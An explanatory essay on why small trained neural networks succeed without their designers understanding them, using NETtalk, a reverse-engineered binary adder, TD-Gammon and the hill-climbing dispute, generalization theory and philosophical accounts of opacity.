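# Explaining why a small neural network works when its designers do not know

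## How a network can succeed without its designers knowing why

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes numbers as input (the brightness of pixels, say, or a code for each letter of a word), does arithmetic on them, and outputs numbers that stand for an answer. Its designers choose the general form of the function and the examples it learns from, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the weights. If training goes well, the network gives right answers, often on cases that were not among the examples. The designers can read every weight but may still be unable to say how the weights produce the answers. This is true of the networks behind commercial chatbots, and it can be true of a network with a few hundred weights.

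### A function with adjustable numbers

The basic element of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias (another adjustable parameter), and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and no bias, a unit turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the inputs 1 and 4 into −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. Without an activation function that bends, as ReLU does at zero, a network with many layers could compute no more than a network with one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

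Hidden units are the units between a network's inputs and outputs. Nobody tells the network what the values of these units should stand for. In a network that chooses among several answers, the last layer gives each answer a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest score is the network's choice.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network with logits, designers usually convert the scores into probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how a small change would alter the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

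new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The formula doesn't specify a method for doing the task. Training changes each weight to lower the loss, regardless of how that affects the network's inner workings.

The weights start out random because hidden units in the same layer that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. Researchers call the random starting point the seed, and different seeds lead to different final weights. Designers also hold back some examples as test data, since a network could score well on its training data just by storing the examples. Success on examples outside the training data is called generalization. It is evidence that the weights hold more than a stored list, but it doesn't show what else they hold.

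Two kinds of network come up often. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for researchers to study, includes one with two hidden units and ten weights that reads two numbers and points to the second-largest. Its makers also give a version with hand-set weights, all of them +1 or −1. When an item x arrives, the first unit (h) and the second (k) update like this:

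new h = ReLU(x − h + k)
new k = ReLU(−x + h − k)

After the last item, the logit for the first position is h − k and the logit for the second is k − h. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the state (h, k) goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (2, 0). The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly points to the 3.

A transformer processes the items of a sequence in parallel. It turns each item into a list of numbers and then applies attention. In this step, it compares each position with other positions, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their shares. The transformer's weights determine what counts as a good match and what information passes. A small layered network then processes the numbers at each position separately. Transformers that write text produce one item, append it to the input and run again.

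### What the designers decide and what training decides

The designers choose the architecture, which includes the number of layers and units, how they connect, and the activation function. They also choose how inputs and outputs are coded, the training data, the loss, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Training sets the weights, which determine what each hidden unit responds to and whether the network works as a lookup table, a general rule or a mixture of the two.

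When designers say "We built it", they are right about the architecture and the training procedure. But if they run the same code from two seeds and get two different sets of weights, they can't use their knowledge of the code to work out how the two networks differ inside, because the code is the same for both. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineers trained networks, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that networks are very good at what they do, but "by default, we have no idea how they work".

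People have both hand-coded and trained small networks to add numbers, which makes the two approaches easy to compare. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It has one list for weights that someone worked out by analysis and another for weights that a general-purpose training algorithm found. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) has since reported a hand-coded adder with 5 parameters, designed by an AI agent. Whoever sets a weight by hand can explain what it does because they chose it for that purpose.

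The makers of a trained adder have to inspect it to find out what training produced. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), a self-published account by a programmer and an AI model, describes reducing a trained adder to 57 parameters. In an earlier version, they had let training place the ten digits anywhere on an ellipse. When they inspected the result, the two axes differed by half a percent, so training had in effect settled on a circle. They also compared two of the network's weight tables, found them dissimilar and took this as a sign that forcing the tables to be equal would fail, but doing so worked.

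Writing a network's weights by hand, instead of training them, works best when an algorithm for the task is already known. The earliest networks were hand-written, and AI systems have recently revived the practice. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues had AI agents write the weights of transformers directly, without training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, every run with the strongest agent reached 100% accuracy on new examples, and a fresh session could rebuild each network at the same accuracy from a description of at most 200 words. The agents mostly translated known algorithms into weights. They did worse where no algorithm was known, and on one language task, recognizing paraphrases, their networks scored lower than always giving the most common answer would.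 Raw images are harder still. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), networks that an AI model wrote by hand sorted small photographs into ten classes with 21% to 28% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. According to the paper, this is because a weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer can name.

So people train networks largely because they can't write the method down, and when training succeeds they still don't have it written down.

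### NETtalk

The rules for pronouncing written English are hard to write out. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have". Speech programs of the 1980s combined pronunciation rules with a long dictionary of exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave their network, NETtalk, neither the rules nor the dictionary. It took seven letters at a time as input and had to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units and 26 output units, which described a sound by features such as where in the mouth a speaker forms it. The network had 18,629 weights, counting a threshold for each unit.

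NETtalk got 95% of the sounds right after 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech. Without further training, it got 78% right on the child's next 439 words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on a thousand common English words, and 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any training on the rest of it. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, trained another version on most of the dictionary and tested it on 1,000 words he had left out. It got 90% of the sounds right but only 49% of the words, because a word counted as right only if every sound in it was right.

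NETtalk could not have been storing the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random errors to its weights to see how much it tolerated, and concluded that about four bits per weight were enough. At that precision, the whole network held about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary. NETtalk had therefore learned regularities of English spelling, but its designers could not say which ones, because they had not built any in.

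To find out why their network worked, the designers averaged the activity of each of its 80 hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound. This gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped the lists by similarity, merging the closest ones first, until all of them were joined in a single tree. The deepest split in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. When they repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starts, the weights were completely different but the trees were nearly the same.

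Below that first split, the evidence is less consistent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that vowels fell into groups mainly by letter, and consonants more by sound. Rosenberg, averaging over sounds alone and using a version with a different output code, found almost the reverse, with vowels grouped by tongue position and consonants by their usual letter. The finer structure may depend on the version of the network or on what the analyst averages. Examining single units didn't settle the question either, because although one responded only to vowels, most took part in several regularities at once. The trees show which sounds the hidden layer treats alike, but not the arithmetic that gives "have" its short vowel.

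### An adder without logic gates

Casey Primozic, a programmer, came closer to explaining the arithmetic by using a much smaller network. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes how he trained networks to add two 8-bit numbers and drop any overflow. Given 01001011 and 11010110 (75 and 214), the correct output is 00100001 (33), because the sum is 289 and dropping the overflow subtracts 256. The network has sixteen inputs, one for each bit, with 0 encoded as −1 and 1 as +1, and eight outputs for the bits of the answer.

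Computer chips add binary numbers with logic gates. In each column, a few gates work out the digit and the carry, and the carry moves to the next column. Primozic expected the network to arrive at something similar. He thought it might need at least eight layers, because in a sum like 11111111 + 00000001 the carry has to pass through every column. He had even designed an activation function, Ameo, so that a single unit could act as any two-input gate.

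He began with a network of five layers and several thousand parameters, and the networks kept working as he removed layers and units. The smallest to reach a perfect score had 422 parameters and three layers, of 12, 10 and 8 units. He checked accuracy on 32,385 input combinations, which he says is every possible combination (there are 65,536 if the order of the two numbers counts).

He could not tell how the network worked by looking at the 422 numbers, but he noticed that many of them were close to round values such as 1, 0.5 and −0.25. So he rounded those from time to time during training and let training adjust the rest. After he had done this several times, he could see a pattern.

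In the first layer, a unit's weights double from one bit to the next, and the two numbers have matching weights on matching bits. Suppose the pattern were exact, with the weight c on the lowest bit of each number, 2c on the next, then 4c, and so on. The value of a binary number is the sum of its bits times the same doubling series, so for two numbers a and b the unit's weighted sum comes to

2c × (a + b) + a constant

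The unit adds the two binary numbers before it applies its activation function. Each digit's weight is double that of the digit to its right, so the weighted sum turns two rows of digits into a single quantity, like a voltage. Digital-to-analog converters use the same doubling to turn stored bits into the signal that drives a loudspeaker.

The network still has to turn that quantity back into binary digits. When counting upward in binary, the last digit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the digit before it goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the one before that goes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Each digit of the answer is therefore a regular wave as a + b grows. Ameo's graph happens to look like one period of a flattened sine wave. When Primozic plotted the output of several first-layer units against the total, he saw waves, including some with periods of 4, 8 and 32. For at least some output digits, one such unit had already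 performed nearly all the computation needed.

People and circuits that add column by column have to carry, but this network does not, because its first layer adds everything at once. The later layers combine the waves and flatten their tops and bottoms, pushing the values towards −1 and +1. Where the first layer lacked a wave that an output digit needed, the later weights approximated it by adding waves of other periods.

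Primozic tested the idea by replacing Ameo with an ordinary sine function and training again. The new network worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π. This is good evidence for the main mechanism. His account of the remaining output digits is looser, and because he rounded weights during training, he explained a somewhat tidied network. Still, the original network used Ameo to produce waves, although he had designed it to imitate logic gates.

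### What counts as small

Researchers call networks of very different sizes "small". AlgZoo's networks have from 8 to 1,408 parameters. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 parameters to study how long such networks take to generalize on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses transformers with 10.63 million parameters to study how arithmetic skills develop during training. A language model with tens of millions of parameters still counts as small, because the models behind current chatbots have billions, and in some cases more than a trillion. At one weight per second, a person could read through Primozic's adder in seven minutes, while a model with 100 billion weights would take about 3,200 years.

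Small networks are also quick to retrain. Sejnowski and Rosenberg needed a few days to train NETtalk on the computers they had. A modular-addition transformer in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) trained in 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a researcher can try dozens of seeds, or remove a part and retrain to see what changes. The transformer's task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can test it on all of them and measure its accuracy exactly.

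Even under these conditions, researchers may not find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center has put substantial effort into a recurrent network with 432 parameters, ten more than Primozic's adder, but has not fully explained it.

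## The different questions inside "why does it work?"

Someone who asks why a network works may want to know about its weights, its training, its design or its task. A good answer about one of these can leave the others unanswered. For example, Primozic's account of how his adder works doesn't explain why training produced that method. It helps to separate five questions and name each one.

### Five questions

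1. The mechanism question: how do these particular weights turn an input into the right answer? An answer follows the computation through the hidden units, and lets someone predict what the network will do if a weight or an internal value changes.
2. The training question: why did the training procedure, from its random start, arrive at weights that work, and at these ones in particular?
3. The generalization question: many settings of the weights would fit the training examples and fail on everything else. Why is this network not one of them?
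4. The design question: which of the designers' choices could change without the network falling below a stated level of success? Researchers answer it by changing one choice at a time and retraining, as they have done with networks that solve puzzles.
5. The task question: what regularity in the task makes success possible? The regularity is there whether or not anyone trains a network on it, and sometimes it is what people want to find, as when mathematicians train networks on data about knots.

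For several of the small networks described so far, one question has an answer but another does not. The mechanism of the Alignment Research Center's hand-set network for picking the second-largest number is fully known, but there was no training to explain. Inspecting their adder's weights misled Zarechnev and Claude about a design question, which they settled by trying the change. NETtalk's success showed that English spelling has regularities a network can learn, but not which of them NETtalk used.

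Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that philosophers writing on opacity usually distinguish not understanding what a trained model has learned from not understanding how it learned it. These correspond roughly to the mechanism question and the training question.

The questions partly overlap. A complete account of an adder's mechanism would also show that it gets unseen sums right, because anyone could check that the arithmetic holds for every input. But a researcher can measure an adder's accuracy on every possible sum without learning how it adds.

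### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network, is a good test of these distinctions because researchers disagreed in print about why it worked. Two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end, and a row of occupied points blocks the way. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the number of possible positions at over 10^20. Each turn has several hundred combinations of roll and move, too many for a program to search far ahead, so a strong program must judge positions well.

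Tesauro's network estimated the game's result from the number of checkers at each location. To choose a move, it scored every position the roll allowed and picked the best one. During training it played both sides. Its weights were random at first, and its early games could run to several thousand moves.

A position in backgammon doesn't come with a right answer attached, and the result arrives only at the end of the game. Tesauro therefore used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each estimate towards the one that follows it:

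change in weights = α × (next estimate − current estimate) × sum over k from 1 to t of [λ^(t−k) × slope of estimate k]

Here α is the learning rate and t is the number of the current position. The slope shows how estimate k would respond to a small change in each weight. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the current position counts in full, the one before it for half and the one before that for a quarter. So if the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the rule pushes the 60% estimate up and pushes earlier estimates up less strongly. After the last move, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

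The best network with only the raw board as input had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It roughly matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encoded important expert concepts, and the resulting network beat every earlier backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players in 1991. Version 2.0, which also searched two moves deep, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These are short matches for a game with dice, but experts who analysed the program's moves rated it close to the best humans, and better than them at judging complex positions. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the same risky move when they opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1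 or 5-1. After Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, tournament players largely switched to the alternative that it rated higher.

Tesauro wrote that a complete understanding of the learning process was "still far away", but he offered three partial explanations, which answer different questions. The first is about how the network chose good moves with inaccurate estimates. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is too coarse for master-level choices, but the positions it compared on a given turn were so similar that their errors were nearly equal and cancelled out. The second is about the order in which the network learned. It began with simple concepts that a weighted sum of the inputs can express, such as "exposed checkers are bad", and these were enough for it to play better than a typical human beginner. Only later did it learn concepts that depend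 on the rest of the board. The third is about the game itself. Dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, help ensure that even random games end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions.

### Backgammon without the learning rule

If TD learning was responsible for the success, a much cruder method should fail. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) tried one such method, hill-climbing. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, with all 3,980 weights starting at zero. They added random noise to the weights of the current champion, played the altered copy against the champion, and kept the change if the copy won more than half of the games. The method uses only the results of whole games, without computing slopes or estimating who will win.

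In this simple form, the networks improved quickly and then got stuck. A few games with dice can't reliably show which of two similar players is better, so a lucky challenger could replace a good champion. Pollack and Blair therefore had the two players repeat each game with the sides exchanged and the same dice. They also moved the champion only slightly towards a successful challenger:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

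At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. This threshold rose to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players produced by this method won about 45%.

From this, Pollack and Blair inferred that TD learning was not essential to TD-Gammon's success, and that the main causes were self-play and the game of backgammon. They argued that self-play helps because the opponent improves along with the learner. A learner that plays itself can also settle into a narrow style that its opponent never challenges, but they thought backgammon's frequent reversals of fortune prevent this.

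They gave more evidence in a longer version, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998). To test self-play, they trained networks against fixed opponents of three strengths and compared them with a network that trained against itself under otherwise similar rules. Averaged over four runs, self-play did better than all three. The learner soon had little left to learn from a weak opponent, and at first it hardly ever beat a strong one. To measure reversals, they took positions from their network's games against itself and played each one to the end 200 times with different dice rolls. While the two sides could still hit or block each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%.

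The longer version also showed that the crude method needed some care. When Pollack and Blair repeated the original run ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. When they raised the winning requirement based on how often challengers won, instead of at fixed times, all ten were competitive. They also softened their claim, writing that TD learning, "while providing some advantage, was not essential".

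### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair had assumed that the raw-board networks Tesauro published in 1992 would win about 45% of games against Pubeval. Nobody had checked, because Tesauro had measured those networks against other programs. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, tested them against Pubeval, with 10,000 games for each network. His network with 10 hidden units won 50.7%, the one with 20 won 55.7% and the one with 40 won 60.2%. The fair comparison is with the 20-unit network, whose design was almost the same as Pollack and Blair's. By his estimate, the gap between 56% and 40–45% corresponds to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

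Tesauro also offered a working hypothesis that the weaker networks made almost no use of combinations of features. Pubeval scores positions with weighted sums of the raw board, one for races to the finish and one for everything else. A network with hidden units should be able to beat it by taking combinations of features into account, and Tesauro's did. He repeated the hill-climbing experiment with slightly different noise, reached 41%, and found that the weights were still very small when improvement stopped. Both sides used an S-shaped activation function, which is almost a straight line for small totals, so hidden units with such small weights add almost nothing to what a single weighted sum could do. He reported only the average size of the weights. Testing how closely a plain weighted sum could reproduce the hill-climbed network's choices would have been a more direct check.

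Most of the dispute was about the design question, and the answer depends on how good a player has to be to count as a success. Pollack and Blair showed that a designer can do without TD learning if 40% against Pubeval is enough, but their experiment gives no reason to think that hill-climbing could match the 56% that TD learning reached with almost the same network. Their inference that the learning rule was not the primary cause therefore went further than their results. The test with fixed opponents is better evidence that self-play mattered, at least for hill-climbing. The master-level program also had hand-designed inputs and search, and neither experiment tested which of its parts made it strong.

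Pollack and Blair also proposed an answer to the task question. They measured the reversals carefully but did not train the same learner on a game that resembles backgammon but lacks reversals, so the link between reversals and learning remained a conjecture. Tesauro's reply addressed the mechanism of the hill-climbed networks and the possibility that hill-climbing had failed to find anything more complicated than a weighted sum.

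Neither side explained how TD-Gammon's weights produce a score for a position. Tesauro had looked at the weights of an early network and seen spatial patterns that roughly matched features an expert programmer might have designed, but he did not trace how they combine into a score. According to Pollack and Blair, IBM kept the final version's weights as a trade secret, so few other people could have tried to explain them.

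### What the random-label experiment ruled out

The dispute also left the generalization question open. At 50 or 60 moves a game, 200,000 games contain about ten million positions, so training on them covered almost none of the 10^20 positions the network might have to evaluate.

Statistical learning theory gives the standard account of generalization. It starts from all the functions an architecture can express, one for each setting of the weights, and measures the capacity of this collection, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples for which the collection can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling. If the capacity is low compared with the number of training examples, then with high probability every function in the collection has nearly the same error on the training data as on new data from the same source.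 This guarantee therefore holds whichever weights training picks.

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, but a defender of this account could reply that training only reaches a small and simple part of the collection. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then again after replacing every label with a random one. One network, with 1,649,402 weights, got 100% of the training images right in both cases. On new images, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones.

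The images, architecture and training settings were the same in both runs, so they cannot by themselves explain why the results differed by 76 percentage points. The experiment also showed that training could find a function that fits random labels, which means the set of functions it could reach had too much capacity for the theory to guarantee anything useful. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the network's success by regularization either. Regularization refers to techniques, such as penalizing large weights, that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. The same network scored 89.05% with two such techniques switched on, so they help, but it achieved most of its success without them.

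Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theory. A network needs low capacity for a guarantee, but it can succeed without that guarantee. The experiment showed that low capacity was not why networks like these succeeded.

### Simplicity as an explanation

According to most of the newer explanations, training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, had argued that generalization depends largely on which functions a model can represent and which of them it favours in advance, and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further, arguing that the random-label result never required a new theory.

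One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty that grows steeply with the power. If the data lie on a line, the fit with the smallest penalty is a line, which predicts new points well. If the data are noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit it. Zhang's networks behaved the same way, but nobody finds the polynomial mysterious. Wilson also shows a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples, fitting photographs with partly random labels perfectly and still doing reasonably well on new ones.

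His formal argument uses a bound that has been in textbooks for years. Before looking at the data, give every possible function a share P of a total of one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. This bound depends on the function that training found, and the size of the whole collection doesn't enter into it. A natural choice is to halve P for every extra bit that a function takes up as a compressed file. Suppose that a network fits 50,000 training images and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ at 5%, its error on new images is then at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that reproduces random labels for those images has to store them, which takes about 166,000 bits for ten classes, and the formula then allows an error of more than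 100%. So the bound separates the two cases in Zhang's experiment, as the older measures could not. Wilson cites a result of this kind for a real network with millions of parameters, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Such a bound bears on the generalization question but not the mechanism question, since it considers only the network's size as a file. Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random, with no gradient descent, until they found a set that fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way, so at least in those experiments, the way the weights were found was not what made the networks generalize. Wilson's explanation is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize take up far more of the space of possible weights.

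Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to these explanations, and to Wilson by name. The older theory includes a proven link between the simplicity of a collection of functions and generalization. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it, because a function that is short in one code can be long in another. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem, since the curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, α. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that bounds like Wilson's can give informative numbers, but only if the functions that fit the data also compress well in the chosen code. That is an assumption about the data, and in their view calling it Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses) makes it look like a general rule of method.

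Both sides can be right about the bound. It is valid for any code chosen in advance, so a small result does show that a particular network will do well on new data from the same source. It doesn't explain why the result is small for photographs. Wilson answers that both neural networks and real-world data lean towards patterns with short descriptions, though he adds that researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors produce this tendency in networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible ways to complete the explanation. The world may be simple, the people who collect datasets may make them simple, or each field may have its own regularities. They endorse none of these, but they consider the first too sweeping to explain much. The remaining question is therefore partly about training and partly about the tasks.

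Small networks make the difficulty easier to study but don't remove it. When researchers can test a network on every possible input, they can measure its error exactly and don't need to bound it. They still have to explain why the network is right on inputs it wasn't trained on, and in some cases why this happens only long after it has fitted its training examples, a delay known as grokking.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Example |
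|---|---|---|
| How do these weights produce right answers? | A step-by-step account of the computation that correctly predicts the effect of changes to it | The first layer of Primozic's adder sums the two numbers |
| Why did training find such weights? | Snapshots of the network during training, and reruns with other seeds or learning rules | TD-Gammon picked up simple concepts before those that depend on the rest of the board |
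| Why does the network succeed on unseen cases? | Controls such as random labels, and bounds that apply to the trained network | A network that compresses well has a provably small gap between training error and true error |
| Which design choices does success depend on? | Retraining with one choice changed, against a fixed standard of success | Against Pubeval, hill-climbing reached 40–45% and TD learning 56% with nearly the same network |
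| What regularity in the task makes success possible? | Measurements of the task, and the same training on a version without the regularity | Backgammon's frequent reversals, which Pollack and Blair measured but did not compare with a game that lacks them |

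## Why seeing every weight is not the same as understanding

Anyone who has a network's weights can work out its answer to any input with pencil and paper. They may still be unable to answer the mechanism question, even for a network with ten weights. One example is the Alignment Research Center's hand-set network for picking the second-largest of two numbers. A reader can follow the inputs 3 and 5 through its update rules, get the right answer and have no idea why it is right. The reason becomes clear from the difference between its two hidden units, d = h − k. When an item x arrives, both units apply ReLU to the same quantity, x − d, but with opposite signs. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so

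new d = x − d

Since d starts at 0, after one step it equals the first number, and after two it equals the second number minus the first. The network's logit for the first position is d and its logit for the second is −d, so it picks the smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two. All of this follows from the ten weights, but only someone who thinks to look at h − k will see it.

### Kinds of opacity

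The best-known definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if, at a given time, the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because their steps are too fast and too complex to check. In a paraphrase on Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, a process is opaque if the person who has to decide can't survey its steps in time.

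Primozic's adder has only 422 parameters, so a person with a printout of them can do any sum the way the network does it. This takes 392 multiplications, or a little over an hour at ten seconds each. Whether the adder is opaque to this person depends on which elements are relevant. If they are the weights and the arithmetic, the adder is no longer opaque once the person has the printout. If they include the fact that the first layer sums the two numbers, the adder was opaque to Primozic until he noticed that fact. Humphreys leaves open which elements are relevant, remarking that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count.

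Other philosophers have objected to the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people involved. Primozic removed most of the adder's opacity by working at it, so that opacity did come from such limitations, at least in large part.

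Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from what scientists need transparency for, which includes explaining results and catching errors. Creel separates three kinds of knowledge:

- functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows;
- structural transparency is knowing how its code carries the algorithm out;
- run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

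A person can have one of these without the others. For example, reading the code would not reveal an error caused by cosmic rays flipping bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. Creel also argues that tracing every step is not enough. Someone who has followed one input through a program may not know what the program does with other inputs, or how much each step contributed to the result. She points out that a person can trace every unit's response to an image in a small neural network and still not know why the network classified the image correctly.

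In 2022, the philosopher of science Florian Boge developed the distinction between how a network learned and what it learned, meaning the features of the data that it came to rely on. He thinks ordinary simulations can be opaque in a similar way to the "how", because their computations are complex too. But he thinks the "what" is a new problem that comes with networks, because scientists write a simulation's concepts into it themselves.

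| Question | With the adder's 422 numbers printed | After Primozic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm does it follow? (functional) | Unknown | Mostly known: it sums the two numbers, then turns the total into digits with waves |
| How do its parts carry this out? (structural) | Anyone can trace a sum, but not say what each unit contributes | Known for the first layer, less well for the later ones |
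| What happened in a particular run? | Unknown, since the printout doesn't show the input or the machine | Still unknown |
| How did it learn? | Unknown | Still unknown |
| What did it learn to rely on? | Unknown | Mostly known: the total of the two numbers |

Printing the weights at every step of training would give a complete record of how the adder learned, but the reader would have thousands of pages to interpret instead of one. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the whole training history. They still have to decide what would count as understanding.

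### The argument from size

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" in research on explainable AI, which treats opacity as a property of the system itself. On this view, it results from the system's complexity and from the fact that the system doesn't compute with symbols that people can read. The simplest version blames size:

1. People understand a computation only if they can keep in mind everything its result depends on.
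2. People can keep only a few things in mind at once.
3. A large network's output depends on thousands or billions of weights, and no small group of them accounts for most of it.
4. Therefore, nobody understands a large network.

Size seems to be part of the reason people can see every weight in a network and still not understand it. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. Most people can follow a tree with five questions, but nobody could take in one with a million, even though each question would be just as simple. Other features of networks seem less to blame. ReLU, for instance, works like an income tax with a tax-free allowance, because its output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in proportion to the input above it.

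People don't need to keep every detail in mind if they can find a pattern. The first layer of Primozic's adder has 192 weights, and most of what matters about them is that they double from one bit to the next. Engineering students learn how a processor with thousands of transistors works without memorizing where each transistor goes.

Size is also a poor guide to which small networks are opaque. A subtraction can be hard to spot in just ten weights. The Alignment Research Center has not fully explained a network with only ten more parameters than Primozic's adder. Even if 400 numbers are too many to keep in mind, so that both networks count as large, size can't explain why a programmer worked out most of the adder while a research organization has not fully explained the other network. A better explanation would be that people can find a short description of one set of weights but not of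 the other.

### Understanding as a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat a compact description as necessary for understanding, at least for people as they are now. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that people who know this code can vary it and apply it to other problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

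Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the condition with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a list like this for Go, and any short one leaves out much that would still improve play. A network that plays Go well therefore has to reflect the complexity of the game. Recognizing objects may be similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and they can't derive these facts from a general principle. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

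If this is right, some successful networks may have no compact description, and by this standard nobody could understand them. But people understand a gas through its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules, so perhaps a description that leaves out most of a network would be enough. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the molecules of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. They add that a compact description could not perform a task that depends on a large body of incompressible facts. The second argument is convincing if the description has to play Go by itself, but less convincing if it only has to explain why the network preferred one move to another, or what a particular group of units does.

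Lillicrap and Kording thought that people might one day understand an ImageNet network, or prove that they can't. Some evidence supports optimism about tasks that have a short rule. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), networks typically become simpler as they switch from memorizing their training data to generalizing, by measures such as the length of their shortest description.

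A short description also has to use terms that people can reason with. The ten-weight network can be written down in a few lines without mentioning subtraction. How well people can reason with a description is harder to measure than its length, although the Alignment Research Center has proposed counting, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to coincidence.

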